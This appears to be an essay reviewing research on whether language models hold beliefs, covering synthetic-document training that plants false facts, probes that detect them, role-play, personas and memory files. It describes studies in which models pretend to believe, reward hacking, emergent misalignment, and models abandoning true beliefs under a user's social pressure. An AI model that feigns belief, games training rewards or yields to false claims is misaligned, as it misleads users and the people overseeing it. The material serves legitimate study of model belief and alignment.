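Training worked better the more likely the original model already was to choose the false answer, and the gravity model is an extreme case of this pattern. This initial plausibility accounted for nearly 60% of the differences between facts on most of the tests. Plausible facts generally took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but implausible ones benefited from more. Weiskopf's requirement that beliefs should change together helps explain why a new law of gravity is so much harder to plant than a new fact about Kansas. The fact about Kansas has to displace only a few others, whereas the law of gravity conflicts with almost everything the model has learned about physics.

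### Do planted facts look like known ones inside the model?

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted and original versions of each fact. The probe usually classified the planted version as true and the original as false, except for the least plausible facts. But it did this for prompted models as well as trained ones, and the prompted models often dropped the same facts when challenged. The probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim the model is only going along with.

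They then ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts that the model already knew. They trained simple probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these facts at a time, then had each probe classify statements about the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. But when the researchers had used documents to plant them, these probes could not distinguish any of the false events set after the end of the training data, or three of the five earlier ones, from what the model knew.

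A probe could detect a planted fact even if the model believes it. One such probe relied partly on activity that usually accompanies hypothetical scenarios, which might be a sign of doubt. But it also relied on activity associated with normal, unsurprising things, and the synthetic documents used to plant the facts often described them as surprising. The probe may therefore have partly detected how the model learned the facts.

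### Could the model be pretending?

An actor playing a baker who swears by 450°F could improvise recipes and defend the temperature in an argument. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one playing the part of a believer. It suggests that harmful beliefs might make slightly better tests, because a model might refuse to play along with them, but adds that this isn't entirely reliable either.

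In a similar test, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For the technical claims and the earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained one. So the trained model wasn't pretending in the way a model does when told to. It might still be playing a part that it never drops, but we have less reason to call this acting the more kinds of situation it continues in.

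When researchers labelled every training document as false, the model still took on all but the least plausible facts. A person who read thousands of documents labelled as false would hardly come to believe them, so the model doesn't acquire beliefs quite as we do. Such documents would also be a strange way to produce a belief if belief required past conscious endorsement. But training can also teach a model to pretend without planting the fact. When the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, it went back to the truth once they removed the instructions.

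Smith and colleagues point out that planting a fact doesn't give researchers an independent way to know what a model believes, because they have to check whether the training worked with much the same tests they would use for any other belief. A model can also do well on some tests while the fact fails to guide something else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to give a model a belief about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its work. It then tested whether the belief would stop the model from becoming more generally badly behaved after it learned to cheat. The belief didn't stop this, although a deep enough belief might have changed how the model interpreted its cheating.

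### One number behind sixteen responses

Planting a fact in a model shows how far that fact spreads. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder instead asked whether a model's sixteen responses to each case were consistent with one another. The cases included the games of Werewolf, profiles of patients who might have chronic kidney disease, and descriptions of social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each patient, the responses included an estimate of how likely the disease was and a decision about whether to recommend a screening test.

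Smolin and Wilder assume that the responses to each case depend on a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, they use this formula:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The numbers α and β describe how the model makes a particular kind of decision, and they are the same for every patient. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β.

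Suppose a model recommends screening half the time when z is 0.2. If β is 3, then α must be about 4.16. For a patient with z = 0.3, the formula gives a logit of −0.85 × 3 + 4.16, or about 1.62, which is a probability of 83%. For a patient with z = 0.1, the probability is 8%. If β were only 0.5 and the halfway point stayed the same, the model would recommend screening for 57% of patients like the first and 40% of patients like the second. Its opinion would still affect its decisions, but an observer who knew the opinion couldn't predict them very well.

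A single hidden number, z, explained about 60–90% of the variation in the most capable models' responses, whether the researchers used the stated probabilities to predict the decisions or the reverse. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions. When the researchers asked a capable model directly for a probability, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined.

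The predictions also worked for new kinds of decisions. The researchers could fit the formula to decisions with stated thresholds and stated costs, then predict whether the model would accept a bet. They could also fit it on two subjects and predict decisions in the third. These predictions still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation for the most capable models but were much less accurate for weaker ones. An observer could not make such predictions about a parrot that had learned a separate phrase for each question.

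A model can form its opinion about a patient only after reading the profile, but it also needs general information that the profile doesn't supply, such as the fact that kidney disease becomes more common with age. The consistent decisions therefore suggest that something in the weights guides how the model reads new cases, but they don't show that it consists of separate standing beliefs about age, blood pressure and so on. Researchers could look for such beliefs by using the same method on obscure facts from training, asking for sixteen different responses that depend on when a bridge opened or who designed a lighthouse.

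### What happens to an opinion during reasoning?

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depends on its reasoning. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each subject. For each case, the model wrote five separate lines of reasoning without giving a number. The researchers then returned to the end of each one five times and asked for a probability each time, which produced 750 answers for each model and subject.

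Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike, but the opinions didn't come entirely from the reasoning. The researchers could usually predict a model's responses after one line of reasoning from its responses after a different one, though less accurately than when the reasoning was the same. The weights and the details of the case seem to give the model an initial leaning, which the reasoning strengthens or changes, as deliberation might for a juror.

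By contrast, Qwen rarely changed its answer while reasoning about a planted fact about cakes, even when the researchers told it to be critical. The experiments used different models and measured different things, so we can't compare the figures directly. Still, this is roughly the difference we would expect between a standing belief and an opinion formed on the spot. A juror may well change her mind during a trial, but a baker who has always used 450°F usually won't change hers by thinking about it for a few more minutes.

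### How firmly does the model hold its answer?

Suppose two people say that the museum is on 53rd Street. One has walked there a dozen times, and the other heard the address once from a stranger. If a passer-by says it is on 51st Street, the second person may turn around, but the first will probably keep going. They gave the same answer, but they will respond differently to new information.

*Same Answer, Different Future* studied this with coins. An observer who starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads, then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a (k + 1) / (n + 2) probability of landing heads. After one head in two tosses, that probability is 2/4, or 50%. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, it is 21/42, also 50%. If the next toss lands heads, the probability rises to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second.

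Weihan Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measure the weight by giving a model m new tosses and estimating two things. The first, a, is how strongly the final prediction still depends on the old evidence. The second, S, is how strongly it depends on the new tosses. The weight is then:

w = m × a / S

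For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. Then w is 16 × 64/16, or 64, so the old evidence counts as exactly the number of tosses it contains.

The nine models were often far from this ideal. When they were given all 64 tosses in order, the evidence was worth between 20 and 53 new observations. When they were given only a summary with the total numbers of heads and tails, it was worth between 9 and 151. The researchers also tested six models in cases where the full record and the summary led to the same estimate. In five of these models, the same 16 new tosses then moved the two estimates by different amounts. The estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far in four of them, and the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far in the fifth.

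An answer can also give way to new evidence more easily than a real belief would. The researchers altered the activations of two small models so that they predicted heads as if they had seen a different record of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most about a quarter of this change remained, compared with over 40% for a real record. The new evidence removed the change, since an unrelated passage of the same length, about a town library, left it in place. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, however, a similar change lasted about as well as a real belief. When three of the models first wrote out the number of heads and tails in their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

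These beliefs were all in the context or the activations. Li and colleagues didn't test facts in the weights, but they propose an experiment that would. Researchers could train one model on many examples of a coin's tosses and another directly on the right probability, until both gave the same prediction, and then show both the same contrary evidence. We could do the same with the museum's address. One model could learn it from maps, directions and visitors' reviews, and another from a single sentence repeated thousands of times. Both might answer "53rd Street", but only the first might ask for a second source when a user said that the museum had moved.

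### Paris against New York

What a model learned in training can conflict with what a user tells it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing false claims, such as that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. They used only questions that the models answered correctly without the false claim, so "Paris" must have been available from the weights. The models reasoned about each question and then gave a final answer.

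The researchers took the model's activations at each layer and each step of its reasoning, inserted each one into a separate run of the model, and checked whether that run mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's dominance is the proportion of these activations that make the separate run mention it. If a model with 80 layers writes 100 tokens, there are 8,000 activations to check. If 2,000 of them produce Paris and 1,200 produce New York, Paris has a dominance of 0.25 and New York 0.15, so Paris leads by 0.10.

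Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested one proposed indicator of consciousness, though they didn't try to establish whether the models were conscious. In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, the source of the claim and any instructions about whom to trust changed how dominant each of two answers was, and dominance helped predict which one the model would choose. When the researchers strengthened one answer in the activations, the model gave it as its final answer in 66.7–85.4% of cases. Given some examples, the models could often predict how dominant their own answers were better than chance.

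The intervention shows that these internal states help cause the final answer, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the prompt, but a model also has to represent New York in order to reject it. Averaging over the whole response reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The experiment also measures only what leads to the answer, so it doesn't show that the representation of either city guides anything else. Researchers could add a second task, such as booking a visit to the French parliament, and test whether strengthening the representation of New York makes the model book a trip there instead.

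### Is it enough to predict what a model does?

Sixteen thermometers in a room will give similar readings, and a single hidden number, the temperature, predicts them all, but none of the thermometers believes that the room is warm. Supposing that something has a belief can likewise help us predict its behaviour even if it doesn't have the belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that a language model has beliefs.

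In an essay on what he calls LLM psychology, Wilder agrees that being predictable isn't enough. Like Dennett, he asks for behaviour we can predict by treating the system as a roughly rational agent. Without some such standard, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs. The standard rules out the thermometers, which have no decisions to make. It also explains why the formula for screening requires a higher degree of belief to make a yes more likely.

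But a hospital computer could meet the standard too. Suppose it looks up each patient's risk of kidney disease in a table and recommends screening whenever the risk is above a threshold a doctor has entered. One number would predict all its recommendations, and they would be sensible. Yet few of us would say the computer believed a patient was ill. A doctor who believed it would also ask about the patient's diet, avoid prescribing certain painkillers and be puzzled by a normal blood test. Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions about one question at a time, so their results don't show whether a model's opinion about a patient guides as wide a range of behaviour as the doctor's belief, or a range nearly as narrow as the computer's risk figure does.

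Planting a fact in a model answers the sceptic better than finding a pattern in what the model already does. After researchers change the weights, the model writes different software for an oven, gives bakeries different safety advice and estimates a different repair bill, although nobody has mentioned the baking temperature. The change in the weights therefore helps to cause all of this behaviour, and it was there before the request. A sceptic can still say the model stores the information without believing it. But comparing the model to a parrot no longer supports that claim, so the sceptic would have to say what else Inga's memory of the address does that makes it a belief.

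## What holds the belief: the model, a character, a conversation or its notes?

If Inga learns the address on Monday and recalls it on Tuesday, the belief was clearly hers overnight. With a language model, it is harder to say who or what would hold the belief. The same weights may be answering thousands of people at once, playing a pirate for one and a tax adviser for another. If the tax adviser says that Austin is the capital of Texas, we could attribute the belief to the weights, to the adviser or to that particular conversation. But the conversation could not have held the belief before the user started it, because it did not yet exist.

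### Models, machines and threads

Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the reasoning, which compares four candidates:

1. The model is the mathematical function that the weights define. It is abstract, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires seems to fit it.
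2. A hardware instance is a machine running the model. But a company may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, and each machine may be handling many other conversations.
3. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example to one that thinks before it answers, and the user would then be talking to something new.
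4. A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate because it lasts as long as the conversation does.

Congdon finds this question interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. The answer matters a great deal, though, for beliefs held before they are stated. Suppose a user opens a new conversation by asking for the capital of Texas. On the thread view, nothing existed beforehand that could believe the answer. If the user had asked for a soup recipe first, the thread would already have existed and could have believed that Austin was the capital while it was giving the recipe. It seems odd that an unrelated request should make this difference.

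Someone who thinks threads hold the belief can reply that every thread has it from the start, because the thread runs on weights that already contain the information. On this view, the weights have only a disposition to produce threads with that belief before the conversation begins. They are like Paterson's clear glasses, which are disposed to become dark but aren't dark yet.

The model's weights are a better candidate than a conversation thread for holding beliefs about facts learned in training, since they exist before the question is asked and will produce the same answer in the next conversation. They are a worse candidate for anything the user says, such as that a meeting has moved to Thursday, because only the thread can use that information.

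Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also deny that the model is the believer, on interpretationist grounds. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their view, we should look for whatever we can predict best by attributing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman choose the individual instance, which they expect to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also to pursue whatever goals its prompt sets.

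This argument works better for desires than for factual beliefs, such as the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas. The pirate and the tax adviser want different things, but both will send a visitor to Austin to see the governor. An interpretationist can answer that we can't attribute beliefs without also attributing desires. Even so, a single belief about Austin helps predict thousands of conversations with different goals, and it would be wasteful to attribute it separately to each.

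### What lasts from one word to the next?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that successive steps of a model's processing have too little psychological connection for any individual to last through a conversation. Only the transcript and the weights carry over, so the user is under a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If Birch is right, even a thread can't hold a belief from one message to the next.

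Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. As a model processes each token, it stores some of its activations and uses them when processing later tokens. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it can use 64,000 connections to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). Each connection carries 128 numbers.

Birch's description leaves out that these connections may carry information that isn't in the transcript. When someone asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second, and it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

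The same example counts against threads. Suppose the service replaces the model after the words "His hunger". The new model has to read the transcript and compute its own activations, and it may finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds in succession, one for each model. If the same model instead moves to another machine, that machine can rebuild almost exactly the same activations from the transcript, so the virtual instance plausibly continues.

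The switch between models would usually go unnoticed for well-known facts, such as Austin being the capital of Texas, because both models learned them in training. But learning the same fact separately doesn't give the models a single shared belief. Similarly, if Inga leaves a tour group halfway and another guide takes over, the group still gets to 53rd Street, but the second guide learned the address on her own.

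### Could a character be the believer?

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. They define a persona as a stable character that we can recognise again, with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The clearest case is the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Another is Aura, Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users think they have discovered after talking to a chatbot for a long time.

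On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. If the assistant gradually turns into Aura, one mind has replaced another. This makes the believer even shorter-lived than a thread. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a persona's behaviour wherever it appears, so the same assistant is present in all its conversations and exists both before and after the user's question.

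Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company uploads the mind of an engineer called Chanda. The company runs several copies at once and wipes their memories at the end of each day. Every copy starts work with the same skills and temperament. If Chanda learned before the upload that steel is denser than aluminium, it would be natural to say that Chanda still believes this each morning, although no copy remembers the day before.

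But if one copy is told that the office is moving, the other copies don't get that information. Similarly, two users could tell the assistant contradictory things about a recent event, and if the assistant is a single mind, it would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think we can accept this, since people's experiences also lead them to believe different things at different times. It is less clear what the model-persona view implies about weights that no machine is running.

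Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on a persona called Aura, then shifted the activations stored from its earlier replies about 15% towards the assistant, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a language model every time with the shifted ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary.

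We have no reason to expect the same adjustment to change the model's answer about the capital of Texas. So a model's beliefs may not all belong to the same thing. A belief about what the model is might belong to a persona, while the belief that Austin is the capital might belong to whatever the model's personas share. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that the instance, the model and the persona are each a coherent boundary for an AI's identity.

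### Playing Darwin

When a model speaks as someone else, we have to decide whether anything believes what it says. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) uses the example of Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen thinks that life was better before they let bards into court. Roberta doesn't believe this herself, but she wants to enjoy the game and has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. Likewise, a model that plays Aristotle and says the Earth is at the centre of the universe might only have information about Aristotle, without believing the claim.

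Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. For each one, they collected 120 false statements the person would probably have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They matched these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then got Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to adopt each character in four ways:

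1. A system prompt described the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
2. The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person, without a name.
3. Ordinary character training adjusted the weights on 300 answers in the character's voice.
4. Open Character Training used a written description of the character's voice and outlook. It trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

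For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways.

The researchers used probes to estimate how true the model represented each statement as being, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama when they changed its weights.

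| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character training | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the misaligned model's false claims were of a different kind. Its probe score rose most for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

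The system prompt got Llama to identify as the character every time, and ordinary character training did so 98.4% of the time. Neither made much difference to what the probes detected. But under all four methods, the probe scored the character's own errors as less false than the matched errors. The gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 questions and answers, 0.93 for ordinary training and 0.56 for Open Character Training. These gaps are on a different scale from the figures in the table, and they don't mean the errors scored as true. After ordinary training, the character's errors scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, while true statements the character would have accepted scored 0.86.

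After ordinary training, a model playing Darwin will therefore say that light travels through the aether, but it usually withdraws the claim when someone objects, often while still speaking as Darwin. It stood by true statements from the character's period 64.9% of the time, so it isn't giving in to every objection. This suggests that the claim about the aether belongs to the role, as the complaint about bards belongs to the Queen. If the model has a standing belief, it is that Darwin's contemporaries believed in the aether.

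We can say this less confidently after Open Character Training. The character's errors moved towards the true end of the scale, and Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. If such a model states the old view, defends it and reasons from it in most conversations, it is at least partway to believing it. Because training changed the weights, this could be true before anyone asks. Sturgeon and colleagues add that the probes might be tracking how plausible a statement sounds. A statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it, with the defence rate rising from about 7% for low-scoring statements to 27% for high-scoring ones.

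### When the conversation changes the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that playing a role can greatly change a probe's readings. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included versions in which the user announced it was "opposite day", so that the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the user expected. They then replayed scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the AI discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

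By the end of the conversation, the probe classified false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false. The model's own answers changed too, with its accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. The readings changed much less when the model read a story about a conscious AI.

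It isn't clear why these results differ from those for Darwin. The studies used different models, and a description of a character may have less effect than a long conversation in which the model seems to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than changes in belief. Role-play is the better interpretation of the argument between the two copies, because a standing belief would hardly change with every speech.

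We also have to check whether a probe's reading persists after the role ends. The readings for general facts about sound and vacuums barely changed during these conversations, so we have more reason to attribute belief in those facts to the model than to any one conversation.

### Has the model really picked a number?

Someone who says "I'm thinking of a number" normally has one in mind before the guessing starts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether this is true of language models. They gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to choose one in secret. A second model then tried to find the number by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so the original conversation continued without this question.

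Most of the models changed their answer at least once in every game. The drift rate is the share of turns after which the answer changes, so three changes in ten turns is a rate of 30%. GPT-4o averaged 43% with numbers and 23% in a version with ten named things, such as animals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were 100% and 12%. Random sampling generally didn't cause these changes, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

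Suppose the user in a guessing game has narrowed the model's number down to 52 or 58. If asked now, the model would say 52. After one more question, whose answer is the same for both numbers, it would say 58. Both numbers fit every answer the model has given, so the user can't tell that anything has changed. The model is disposed to name a number at each moment, but not the same number throughout the game. Asking for the number may cause the model to choose one, rather than reveal a choice it had already made.

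A learned fact, by contrast, doesn't need a record in the conversation. Every conversation starts from weights that favour "Austin", and a few questions about soup or geography don't make "Houston" more likely. Nothing in the weights lastingly favours 52 over 58, so a model that hasn't written down its choice has to work out a number again each time from a conversation that fits several. Luo and colleagues found that the drift persisted unless the context contained the choice.

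The rhyme about the rabbit shows that a model can carry an unstated plan forward in its activations, at least for the length of a line. So a model may be able to settle on a number before stating it. It may not do so because it can answer each question plausibly without choosing one. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its later answers close to its first one, its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%. A user who wants a fair game can also ask the model to write its number where the guesser can't see it.

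### Giving way in one conversation

A model can also abandon something it learned in training. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs so central that a model would keep them even when it couldn't answer an objection. For example, a student may be unable to tell a philosopher how she knows she isn't dreaming, but she will still believe she is awake and act accordingly.

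One study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight newer models available in February 2026. It presented them with five false claims: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings were fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. In each 20-turn conversation, the user appealed to friendship, questioned whether the model could know anything, or used its earlier concessions against it, but offered no real evidence for the claims.

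All the models first rejected the claims, and all eventually gave way in at least one case. Some older models gave way when the user said that partners should share their beliefs. Newer models often resisted this appeal, but gave way after admitting that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data. They then applied that admission to the claim itself, although they could have kept the belief and left the objection unanswered.

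Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the beliefs they tested were not core ones. But their criterion is strict. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as having given way at a turn if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement in any of the five runs. They also didn't test people, some of whom might give way by the twentieth turn just to end the conversation.

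Whether a belief is lost in such a conversation depends on what holds it. If the thread holds it, the thread may have believed at the start that the Earth was round and stopped believing it by the end. If the model or the assistant holds it, the belief survived, because a new conversation begins with the same firm rejection of a flat Earth. In that case, the weights are like the woman whose memory disorder undoes her daughter's correction every night.

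### Otto's notebook and an assistant's notes

Much of the information an AI system uses is not in its weights. Imagine a hotel's booking assistant that runs on a language model. Its system prompt, which the software puts at the start of every conversation, includes the fact that the pool is closed in March. The assistant has noted in a memory file that Mr Okafor, a regular guest, is allergic to feathers. It can also search 4,000 pages of hotel documents, including the boiler manual. We can use the four features that Clark and Chalmers found in Otto's notebook to ask which of these facts the assistant believes before Mr Okafor writes to it this evening.

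Otto uses his notebook constantly. The system prompt is similar because it is in the context for every word the assistant writes. The memory file may also be in the context throughout, if the software loads it automatically. If the assistant has to choose to open the file, it might offer Mr Okafor a feather pillow without checking, like someone who owns a Filofax but often acts without looking at it. The assistant will rarely consult the boiler manual.

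Otto can also get at his information easily. The assistant can use the note about the pool as soon as someone asks about swimming, and it can use the allergy information just as easily once the file is in the context. The manual is more like Lotte's 37 volumes of history than Otto's notebook, because the assistant has to detect that it needs the manual and then search it for suitable words to find the right page.

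Automatic endorsement, the third feature, is harder to assess. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the original model did this only 9% of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Training the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt, raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

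That measure may be too strict. Otto could say "According to my notebook, it's on 53rd Street" and set off at once, and we wouldn't conclude that he doubted it. The study's other test is more informative. With a lens on the activations, the researchers found that words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the original model's prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. After the training, a false fact in the prompt looked much like a true one under the lens. So the original model seems to have followed the prompt without accepting its content.

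A feather allergy conflicts with nothing the model has learned, so the model should accept it more easily. But the trained models tended to attribute invented facts to the prompt even when the facts concerned events after the end of the training data. Sokol and colleagues cite work by Tighidet and others, who could tell from a model's activations whether it was relying on the context or its training when the two conflicted. The models were inconsistent about which they followed, whereas Otto routinely trusts his notebook.

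The last feature is that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past. Leaving consciousness aside, the assistant has no such history with the system prompt, which the hotel's staff wrote, or with the manual. The assistant did write the note about Mr Okafor, after he told it about his allergy, so the note is the closest of the three to an entry in Otto's notebook.

But if the believer is a thread, a different thread wrote last year's note. Tonight's thread would be reading someone else's notebook, as Ingo does when he reads Otto's entries, and it couldn't have believed anything about the allergy before it began. If the believer is the whole assistant, including the weights, the file and the software that connects them, it is reading its own note. It could have believed all year that Mr Okafor was allergic to feathers, as long as it reliably loads the file and acts on it.

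This larger system can also survive a change of model. If the hotel installs new weights but keeps the file, the assistant will still avoid feather pillows, although its answer about the capital of Texas will now come from different training. The system can also keep what it learns. If Mr Okafor writes that his doctor has ruled out the allergy, the assistant can correct the note and start from the corrected version when he books again next year.
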